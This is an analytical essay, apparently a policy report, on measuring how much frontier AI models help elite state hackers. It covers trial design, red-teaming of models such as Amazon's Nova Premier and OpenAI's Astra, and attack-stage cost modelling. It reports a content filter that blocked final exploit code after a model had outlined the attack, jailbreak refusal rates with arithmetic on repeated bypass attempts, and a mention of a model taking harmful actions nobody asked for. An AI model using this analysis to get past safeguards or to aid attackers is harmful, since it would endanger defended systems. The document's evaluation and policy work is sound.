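People tested twice may do better the second time because of practice. Suppose AI makes them 1.5 times faster, and practice makes them 1.3 times faster in the second round. If everyone started without AI, the measured speed-up would combine both effects and come to 1.95. If half of them started with AI, the measured speed-up would be 1.15 for that half and 1.95 for the other, and the geometric mean would be the correct 1.5.

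Randomizing the order of the rounds cancels out learning only if its effect is the same whichever round comes first. Someone who uses AI first may pick up a technique from it and use it in the round without AI. If this makes them a further 1.2 times faster in that round, the trial would report a speed-up of about 1.37. The model's lasting benefit would therefore lower its measured speed-up. This is a real concern with experts, who may need to see a good idea only once.

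A long gap between rounds doesn't make people forget a technique, so evaluators need other ways to check for learning from earlier rounds. The simplest is to compare only people's first rounds, but this takes as many people as an ordinary trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes a mixed design, used with non-experts who planned simulated attacks. One group planned without a model and revised its plans with one the next day. A second group planned without a model and a third planned with one, and neither revised its plans. Comparing the first day's plans shows the model's effect without any learning from an earlier round. But no group revised its plans without the model, so the improvement on the second day combines the model's help with the benefit of a second attempt.

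The two rounds also need different tasks, or people would remember the answer, and the tasks should be about equally hard. Basque and colleagues matched their two programs on length and several measures of complexity, and most participants agreed that the programs were similar, but experts still averaged 5.38 on one and 4.21 on the other. Randomly assigning AI to one of the two programs keeps such differences from biasing the result, but they still add noise, so the trial needs more people. Elite tasks are also harder to match.

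### Why nobody can blind the participants

Many drug trials give the control group a placebo so that patients don't know which treatment they are getting. Chatbot trials can't do this, because participants can see whether they have a chatbot. Participants who expect AI to help may try harder with it, and those who resent losing it may give up early. Paskov and colleagues list such expectancy effects among the problems that the usual remedies from other fields don't adequately solve.

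Expectations don't always change the measured result, however. METR's first group of developers expected AI to speed them up but worked more slowly with it. Objective measures, such as finishing time or whether an attack worked, are therefore safer than participants' own estimates. Evaluators can also keep graders from knowing who used AI, as researchers did in the attack-planning study. This is useful when an expert must judge the quality of an exploit or how quiet an intrusion was, though the grader may recognise the style of AI-written code.

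Giving everyone AI might ease both this problem and some participants' refusal to work without it. Evaluators could randomly assign people to an older or a newer model behind the same interface without telling them which one they had, though experienced users might guess. This would measure only what the newer model adds to what skilled people already use, which is often what a developer needs to know before a release. That difference is likely to be smaller than the gain over having no AI. If the newer model made experts 1.2 times faster than the older one, detecting the difference would take about 150 people doing one pair of tasks each.

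## How uplift to experts is judged without a trial

Few evaluators can recruit 150 experts, or even 50, so most judgements about expert uplift come from indirect methods. Evaluators ask security professionals for their opinion, estimate what AI saves at each stage of an attack, or combine many small estimates into a model of risk. AI companies then compare the results with thresholds in their own safety policies.

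### Expert red-teaming

For the cyber part of *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Amazon's internal security teams worked with the model step by step to write malware that security products would miss. They also gave it versions of open-source programs from before a security fix to see whether it could find the flaws. They concluded that the model stayed within Amazon's critical threshold for offensive cyber operations. Amazon didn't publish the number of testers, any scores, or an estimate of how the testers would have done without the model.

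The verdict also mixes what the model can do with what it refuses to do. Amazon credits the result to the model's refusals and to content filters, which intervened when the conversation turned to advanced evasion. In one automated challenge, the model outlined a workable attack before a filter blocked the final code. A tester blocked by a filter learns little about how much the model would help a state team that had bypassed the filter or stolen the model. METR reviewed Amazon's separate tests of automated AI research and recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards switched off.

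Amazon's biological tests show a more useful way to record expert opinion. An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, gave the model 120 prompts, and three specialists scored each response without seeing one another's scores. Direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Other experts can dispute those scores or repeat the exercise, which they can't do with a one-line verdict.

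Scores of this kind still measure the model's answers, not how much the model helps the expert. Experts are also poor judges of how much it helps them, as METR's first trial showed. Evaluators could check red-teamers' opinions with fairly little extra work by having a colleague of similar skill attempt a few of the same tasks without the model.

### What each stage of an attack costs

Rodriguez and colleagues start from the attack instead of the model, asking which stages are expensive and whether AI makes them cheaper. They compare this to how statisticians track inflation by pricing the same basket of goods each year. Their basket holds typical attacks, which evaluators would price again as models improve.

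To estimate the cost of attacks without AI, Rodriguez and colleagues recruited ten offensive security experts from Google, who estimated the labour and expenses needed to repeat 13 major attacks. These included Stuxnet and the 2020 SolarWinds compromise, in which spies tampered with widely used network software. The experts assumed that a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI tools. The researchers converted the labour into money at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

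| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (building the malicious tool) | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control (communicating with the tool) | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
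| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The shares add up to about 100%, which suggests they are averages over all 13 attacks. But Rodriguez and colleagues describe the leading shares as averages over only the attacks where the stage in question was a bottleneck.

Weaponization is the obvious stage to work through. At $500,000 a year, $206,700 buys about five months of one expert's time. The next step is to find out how much of that work a model can take over. Rodriguez and colleagues' model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 30% of the malware development challenges and about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. They present the possible savings as a heatmap and don't spell out how a solve rate becomes a saving, so the conversion here is only an illustration. Suppose the model attempts every part of the job, and an expert spends 10% of the original time checking its work and then does by hand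 whatever it got wrong:

labour left = 10% + (100% − share of the work the model gets right)

If the model does 30% of the weaponization work, the expert still has to do 80% of the original amount, including checking the model's output. Weaponization then takes 20% less time, but the whole attack takes only about 7% less, because the other stages take as long as before. If checking took 30% of the original time, the model would save no time.

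The result depends heavily on weaponization's share of the total cost, which is probably different for an elite team. The table shows how many attacks a fixed budget would buy for every one it bought before.

| Share of cost spent on weaponization | Model gets 30% of the work right | Model gets 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the team already has its tools) | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| 36% (the average above) | 1.08 | 1.40 |
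| 80% (a hardened target that needs new tools) | 1.19 | 2.78 |

A model could therefore be almost worthless to an agency reusing an old implant but very valuable when the agency attacks something new. Outsiders don't know how often each situation arises.

Using a single salary for everyone also ignores the shortage of specialists that probably limits elite teams. If evaluators gave weaponization work three times the weight of other work to reflect this scarcity, its share would rise from 36% to about 63%, and the gain from the better model would rise from 1.40 to about 2.0.

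Averages also hide the operations that matter most here. Removing one espionage operation, SolarWinds, lowers the average cost of actions on objectives from $525,000 to $16,500. The experts estimated the minimum each stage might cost a sophisticated adversary, but the published averages appear to use the figures for the median expert. Publishing the minimum estimates, and asking former state operators to correct them, would be a modest improvement that needs no trial.

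### Structured estimates of risk

Cost modelling stops short of estimating how much harm follows. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to go the whole way for nine types of attack, from amateur phishing to OC5 espionage. Each model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

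The researchers first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI. They then asked experts how each estimate would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two public benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, the second of which uses real software flaws. A simulation drew values from the experts' ranges thousands of times to produce a range for total harm.

The expert estimates came from a modified Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates separately, usually anonymously, and can revise them after seeing what the others said. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each gave about 50 estimates with upper and lower limits, discussed them in an online workshop and then estimated again.

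The nine experts disagreed a good deal, especially about quantities such as the number of attackers. An expert whose estimates are far from the group's should normally give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert's figure for a factor with AI was a third of the figure without AI, perhaps because the expert overlooked the baseline.

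Those experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks by OC3 groups on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, including OC5 espionage, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. One human expert checked its figures for implausible values.

In the espionage scenario, a leading state's top cyber unit steals missile and aircraft designs from a large defence contractor, using malware that keeps rewriting itself. Current AI *reduced* expected harm in this scenario, and all four factors fell. With a model that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks, the chance of success was about the same as with current AI, whereas it rose in every other scenario.

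Taken literally, this means that elite operators are better off without AI. The simulated experts did argue that AI tools would cause friction and might mislead operators, though they accepted that an OC5 team could probably limit the problem. But Murray and colleagues give a second cause that has nothing to do with hacking. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges with AI than the baseline had, which lowers the average even when the best guess goes up. For quantities, the average comes from this formula:

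average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

If the baseline for some quantity has a best guess of 10 and a range from 5 to 100, with those limits taken as the ends of the distribution, the average is about 24. If a simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the best guess to 11, with a range from 8 to 16, the average drops to about 11. The model therefore records a fall of more than half when the expert predicted a 10% increase. Smaller errors also compound, since a 10% drop in each of four factors cuts the total by about a third.

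There are other reasons to discount the result. When human and simulated experts assessed the same ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The five simulated experts were a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat analyst and a compliance officer, with no attacker among them. The defender's description also called for conservative estimates of what attackers can do. Murray and colleagues had included only scenarios where they expected AI to help noticeably, so a negative result for espionage conflicts with their reason for including that scenario.

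The range reported for OC5 therefore mostly reflects one language model's uncertainty across five roles, and doesn't capture disagreement among people who know how such operations work. The study's "current AI" was a model that solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, while Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 93%.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and say that "one cannot conduct a realistic uplift study of OC5 actors" attacking espionage targets. Their method is still worth repairing because it makes experts state which factor they think AI changes and by how much. Asking for the ratio directly ("How many times more often would the team succeed with this model?") would stop a badly matched baseline from reversing the answer. Former state operators could answer that question for a few factors without revealing how often their agency succeeds.

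### Reports of observed misuse

Evidence from real attackers avoids some of this guesswork. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, including use of Gemini by known state-linked groups from more than 20 countries. These groups researched published flaws, tried to understand security products and asked for help with malicious scripts. Like Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, the analysis is good evidence of which tasks attackers bring to a public model, but it has no baseline for measuring uplift, and the help attackers ask for may not prove useful to them. Such reports also miss anyone who runs a private model, uses freely downloadable weights on their own machines or hides well enough among ordinary customers. Elite teams have the most reason and the most money to do all of these, so we would expect few reports about them whether their uplift was large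 or small.

### Company thresholds

Developers use thresholds to decide what to do with a model when they can't wait for better evidence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, sets two levels of cyber capability. Each level has two conditions, and a model reaches the level by meeting either one.

| Level | Condition | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| High | Develops working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems | What the model can produce |
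| High | Can "meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations" | Help given to people |
| Critical | Finds and builds zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention" | What the model does alone |
| Critical | Plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal" | What the model does alone |

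Only the second High condition is about uplift to a person, and it doesn't specify the person or the baseline. A model could meet it by helping a criminal group even if it didn't help a state team.

Neither Critical condition depends on how much the model helps anyone. A model that tripled the output of an agency's exploit developers but needed them to steer it would stay at High, although it might change what the agency can do more than an independent agent would. A model could also reach Critical while adding little to a state that already has equally good tools.

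Amazon makes the same division in its thresholds for other fields. Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers help that would let a non-expert make and use one, and its threshold for AI research covers a system that can replace human researchers, so neither covers help that makes experts better at their work.

### How OpenAI designated Astra

OpenAI began treating a model as High in February 2026, having already said it would plan as though each new model could reach that level. It made its first Critical designation seven months later, in three steps.

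On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every agentic use of the model for risky actions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met it.

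The September post cites two kinds of evidence, the first of which is benchmarks. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it may have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra turned these flaws into working attacks much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and with much less text. It also found two zero-days during this test.

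The second kind is what OpenAI calls expert-led assessment, which tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built a complete attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

This is strong evidence of capability, and much closer to the work of a state team than a CTF is. It is harder to judge whether it meets the exact wording of the threshold. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" hardened systems, although OpenAI presents its results as examples and may have more. The term "expert-led" also doesn't specify how much the experts did. If they chose where to look and corrected the model's mistakes, the result is better evidence of what Astra can do with people than of what it can do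 alone.

None of the three posts reports a measurement of uplift to experts. OpenAI compared Astra with an earlier model but did not compare experts using Astra with experts using their ordinary tools. It could fairly easily have made a rough version of that comparison in its assessments by giving a second team of equal skill the same browser and the same number of weeks, but not Astra, and reporting what each team found. One pair of teams would prove little, but the result would have been the first public figure of its kind for work this difficult.

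### Acting before the risk is measured

Neither Amazon nor OpenAI had a measurement of expert uplift, and they placed the burden of proof differently. Amazon's testers cleared Nova Premier for release after finding no sign that it had crossed the threshold. In August, OpenAI treated Astra as possibly over the threshold because its tests could not rule that out. Both decisions may have been right, since Nova Premier was a much weaker model.

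There are good reasons for OpenAI's approach. Reliable evidence about elite operators may take years to arrive, or never arrive, and a capable model can do damage long before then. A developer that withholds access can usually grant it later, but it can't take back exploits that a state has already built with the model. Astra's results also suggest that many teams would get at least some real uplift, since few could build those attacks quickly on their own.

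OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants, and says they may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also affect tasks unrelated to security, and that they would stop the task outright for software using Astra through OpenAI's programming interface. At first only a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber capabilities, so most defenders would have to wait. OpenAI had also delayed parts of Astra's development, partly because of a separate risk that the model would take harmful actions nobody had asked for.

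"Cannot rule out" describes the tests as much as the model, and an evaluator with weak tests can never rule anything out. If companies apply the rule to every new model, the label no longer distinguishes unusual models, and there is little reward for building a better test.

A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. A restriction is worth its cost if

chance that elite uplift is large × harm it would cause × share of that harm the restriction prevents > cost of the restriction

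Suppose large uplift would cause $2 billion of harm and the restriction costs defenders and other users $100 million. If the restriction prevented all of the harm, it would be justified when the chance of large uplift exceeded 5%. If it prevented a quarter, the chance would have to exceed 20%. If it prevented a twentieth, its benefits would only equal its costs even if large uplift were certain.

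The third term gets much less attention than the first, and for elite operators it may be the smallest. A state team could use stolen accounts, another company's model or its own. In OpenAI's test of attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but if each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI's monitoring of accounts should lower that chance, and an operation would need much more than one answer. Still, the restriction is probably better justified by the criminals and moderately skilled groups it keeps out than by its effect on the best state teams.

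Treating the risk as present seems right for a model with Astra's results, as long as the restriction is temporary and the developer uses the time to gather evidence. Limited release is an unusually good opportunity to do so. OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers and then widen access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. If a developer has more approved security teams than it can admit at once, it could choose by lottery which ones get access first, then compare how many flaws the early and late groups find in the same weeks. No team would have to give up a tool it already had; having to do that put off many of METR's developers. The waiting teams would still use older models, so the comparison would measure what the new model adds to those. Because all the teams would be defenders, it would measure this for skilled professionals but not for a foreign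 intelligence service.

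## How governments test models for cyber capability in secret

A government can test a model in ways that a company can't because it employs people who have run real operations, can let them discuss their methods with cleared evaluators, and owns networks that real attackers would target. Classified testing, which keeps the tasks, staff or results secret, could therefore include the operators and tradecraft missing from public tests. Britain and the United States both have government bodies that test frontier models. The British body publishes many of its results, while the US government classified much of its cyber testing during 2026.

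### The British institute

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. It isn't a regulator, and developers give it access to their models voluntarily. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the country on defending its networks, is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. GCHQ also takes part in offensive operations, so the centre is much closer than UK AISI to people with elite skills.

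In their public work, UK AISI runs the tests and the centre helps explain the implications for defenders, as Peter Haigh did with the range results. UK AISI has published the number of attempts, the steps completed and the cost of runs on its ranges, along with some of its own mistakes, including the router error on Zero Energy. Outsiders can use these details to dispute the results. UK AISI publishes much less about the individual tasks, to keep them usable.

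UK AISI's published cyber range results don't compare skilled people working with and without a model. If AISI or GCHQ has made that comparison with serving operators, the result is probably secret, so the lack of a public figure is weak evidence that the government doesn't have one.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Government evaluators can test these companies' models before and after release, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That total covers all its work, so the number of hacking evaluations can't be inferred from it. Developers often give CAISI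 versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which avoids the problem that content filters caused in Amazon's red-teaming.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments. When a model runs on its developer's servers, a tester who gives it a secret exploit may reveal that exploit to the company. Running the model inside a government network would remove much of this risk, so evaluators could set tasks based on flaws that no vendor knows about. Experts from several agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which works on AI and national security. The agreements don't show how many such tests have taken place or whether any used secret exploits.

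CAISI used to publish some of its findings, including evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could test without the developer's cooperation because anyone can download them. On 9 June 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that CAISI had orders to stop publishing. Senator Ted Budd responded with a letter on 26 June that praised the DeepSeek evaluations and asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

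Before the reported order, the spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over who should do the testing, according to a May *Washington Post* report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The Nextgov/FCW article also describes plans that appeared to favour the intelligence agencies.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following process.

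| Step | Who is responsible | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Build the test | The Treasury, NSA and CISA | Develop and maintain a classified process for assessing models' advanced cyber capabilities |
| Set the threshold | The same three | Decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model |
| Make the determination | The director of the NSA | Decide after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others |
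| Share the results | The same three agencies | Give assessments to developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Review models before release | The government and developers who volunteer | Establish whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and choose trusted partners for early access |

NIST has only a consulting role, although CAISI, which is part of it, had already run dozens of evaluations.

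The order concerns what models can do, and its text doesn't mention human operators or any comparison between people with and without AI. The classified process may include such a comparison, but a model could become a covered frontier model without anyone measuring how much it helps an expert.

The order's wording leaves some doubt about what the NSA director decides. The sentence assigning "such a determination" to the director follows one about setting the threshold, so the phrase could refer to the threshold, to decisions about individual models, or to both. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* takes it to mean that the director decides which models qualify. Senator Budd understood it as the power to decide when to share assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as covering both the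 threshold and decisions about individual models, and criticises that concentration of authority.

Developers may never learn how their models performed. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, as saying that only the second stage is voluntary: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." That is true at least for released models, which the NSA could test through ordinary access. The NSA would normally need the developer's help to test an unreleased model.

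The order counts the 30 days back from the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. A company that gives a small group early access could therefore go through government review, then a period of limited use, then a public launch.

Thirty days is long enough to run a model on a large set of automated tasks, but it is tight for experiments with people. A team that started building an exploit on the first day and took the BUSBY developers' median of 22 days would have about a week left. An agency that wanted to compare experts with and without the model would have to prepare the tasks and recruit both groups before the 30 days began.

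Section 3 also bars using the order as authority to require a licence or permit for new models, so developers can, at least formally, decline the pre-release review.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret, but not the framework. The official replied that the government need not publish something just because it is unclassified. The same day, Courtney Rozen of Reuters wrote that the official had not immediately explained which metrics the government would use or how it would report results.

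Companies at a White House meeting the next day agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. But the White House did not let attendees scan or photograph the final document, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that the companies were essentially relying on memory. They were still unsure who would review their models and what counted as covered.

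Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August gives the most detail. The framework covers closed models, which others can't download, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security storage, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

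The government also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Evaluators would then test nearly the same system that customers will use. This matters because capability can change late in development, as it seems to have done between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints. But submitting later leaves a company less time to fix any problems the evaluators find.

Models whose weights anyone can download fall outside the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, a policy adviser at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who said the framework was never going to suit Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced Chinese open models. A foreign state team could run either model on its own machines without any company watching. US agencies can also download these models and test them privately, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, but the voluntary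 process wouldn't prompt them to.

It is also unclear how the framework applies to allied governments. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that sources didn't know whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner, and that the British government did not respond to questions. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect UK AISI, which depends on American developers for the strongest models. But UK AISI published new results for OpenAI's Astra models on 1 December, so no restriction has stopped its work altogether.

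### Models under review

Neither the NSA nor any developer appears to have publicly named a covered frontier model by early December 2026, and they have no duty to. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government and the companies don't have to publish the results of reviews or say who took part.

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest known case of a submission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company had given Astra to the government for review and called the process "productive". In the remarks CBS News reported, he did not say whether the NSA had designated it. OpenAI rated Astra Critical under its own policy, so that rating is not direct evidence of the NSA's threshold.

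On 26 June, before the framework was complete, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared it for a broad launch about twelve days later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, treats this as evidence that the process is voluntary in name only. It doesn't describe any testing that officials did in those twelve days, so the case is of little use for judging how well the government can measure cyber capability.

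On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement on the cryptographic capabilities of frontier models. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), US developers had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies studied the matter with the companies and concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but they expected criminals and US adversaries to gain similar capabilities. They did not name the affected systems. They have good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but outsiders cannot check their conclusion without the evidence.

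### The NSA as tester and user

The NSA breaks into foreign computer networks to collect intelligence and helps protect US government networks. General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. In May, The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, citing Politico, reported that he had created a task force across the two organisations. The task force is meant to work out how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified networks, with technical help mainly from the NSA's AI Security Center.

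In August the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wanted "access to all the models". Defense One notes that he did not name the companies involved or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model, and his remarks did not establish that the pre-release programme was fully running. "Access" could mean using a company's online service, running the agency's own copy of a model, or letting a model test the security of classified networks.

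The NSA already uses versions of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally, according to *New York Times* reporting that Defense One summarises. Current and former officials said the agency was using the model to test defences around US military networks and evaluating how well it finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This is probably the closest public example of an elite state organisation trying a frontier model on the kind of work it does. The reports don't mention a control group or any record of how long the same work took before Mythos.

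The NSA may have had an accidental opportunity to compare work done with and without Mythos 5. In June, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers, so parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. If those teams kept logs, analysts could compare their output before, during and after the interruption with that of teams that didn't use the model. Nobody would have had to volunteer to work without AI, but this would be much weaker than a trial because the teams weren't chosen at random and a few weeks is a short time for such work.

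### Mythos on classified systems

The best-known result of classified testing comes from an exercise in which Anthropic and US intelligence agencies used Anthropic's Mythos model on sensitive government systems. It took place through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's initiative with large technology companies and others to secure important software. The two public accounts of what happened differ a good deal.

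An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive and secure systems within hours, but that this did not mean the model could exploit them within that time.

Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim at a Senate hearing on 11 June. He said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, and attributed the claim to General Rudd. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment.

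Finding a flaw is only the first step towards breaking into a system, so Warner's version would show a much greater capability, across far more systems, than the official's. Warner's information was second-hand, and he mentioned the exercise only briefly. The official's account is more careful, but it comes from one anonymous person and leaves open whether Mythos later exploited any of the flaws.

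On present evidence, the official's version is safer to rely on. It is still striking, because classified systems presumably get more attention from security staff than most networks do. But the accounts don't establish whether Mythos started inside the network, whether it had the source code, how much people guided it, or what the agencies' own testers had already found, all of which affect what the result implies about uplift. If the model reported 50 flaws, of which 10 were false alarms and 30 were already on the agencies' lists, it would have added 10 new ones and perhaps saved a lot of time on the rest. If all 50 were real and new, the same few hours of work would have helped an expert team far more.

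More than 100 cybersecurity specialists and executives gave a different view of the model that month, in a letter opposing the administration's restrictions. They called Mythos "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". Their wish to have the restrictions lifted may have biased their judgement, though many of them said they regularly used other models for security work. If they are right, a skilled team that already has another strong model would gain less from Mythos than a team that has none.

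### CAISSI in late 2026

By November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a small body with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, UK AISI.

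CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had no permanent leader. It had hired a director in April, but the government fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was also serving as acting director. The centre had also stopped publishing its research. It may still be testing models, since the May agreements allow classified work, but outsiders can no longer follow what it does.

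Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others think closer ties might bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

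The Associated Press did not identify the office. On 4 October, Trump had announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the force reports directly to him and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including the Pentagon's chief technology officer. CAISSI may or may not report to the force.

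CAISSI's budget is small compared with the resources of the adversaries it would have to imitate. It would pay for one full-sized OC4 operation on RAND's scale. Paying the 45 experts in the earlier example would take about 1% of the centre's annual budget. Building realistic networks, maintaining secure facilities and employing cleared specialists would cost much more.

Executive Order 14409 also tried to address the shortage of people. It gave the federal Office of Personnel Management 60 days to expand the routes into government for cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a programme that recruits technologists. The order set no recruitment target and did not reserve any recruits for testing models. New specialists may well end up in other roles, because people who can judge whether an exploit is good enough for a covert operation are also useful for running such operations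 and for defending government networks.

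## Whether classified testing can fill the gap

Supporters of classified testing can argue that a government can set realistic secret tasks, that it employs the operators whom public trials can't recruit, and that it can keep the results from rival states. The argument about tasks is the strongest.

### Realistic secret tasks

An intelligence agency holds unpublished software flaws, tools that exploit them, and records of which operations worked. Its evaluators could set a task knowing that no solution had appeared online, and they might know how long the work took the first time. Designers of public tests usually have to guess at both.

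A state can also check how many of its own secret flaws a model rediscovers. Suppose an agency holds 12 unpublished flaws in a product, and a model finds 20 real ones, 4 of which the agency already had. The model has added 16 flaws to the team's 12. It has also found a third of the stock, which suggests how exposed that stock is to a rival with the same model. The overlap even gives a rough count of all the flaws in the product, by a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations:

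estimated total = (agency's flaws × model's flaws) / flaws found by both = (12 × 20) / 4 = 60

The estimate will be too low if people and models tend to find the same easy flaws. To measure uplift, the agency would also need to know what its team could have found in the same weeks without the model.

Classified tests could use real secrets, but the developers who built a tool couldn't take part in a test based on it because they would know the answer. Agencies also restrict each secret to the people who need it, so a task designer may not have access to the best tools. Each trial would also show the task to more people, so the tasks would probably come from tradecraft that the agency was prepared to risk.

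Access to secret expertise doesn't guarantee that a task will stay hard. UK AISI built Zero Energy and its other harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, but two models have solved Zero Energy. A private test can also be hard without being classified. GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's private Elite challenges, although it solved 20 of 22 narrower ones at least once. A government's contribution is knowledge of which tasks matter to a state.

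### Serving operators

Classified tests of serving operators using their own tools would supply the baseline that every public study lacks. A commander could also assign people to work without a model during an exercise, whereas METR depended on volunteers, who increasingly declined to take part. But operators who resent the assignment may not try very hard, and if the exercise counts as research, consent rules may limit what a commander can order.

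Classified testing still requires elite operators to leave their operations, and few of them will have the right skills and no prior knowledge of the tasks. With a dozen operators doing one pair of tasks each, a trial would reliably detect an effect only if AI roughly doubled their speed.

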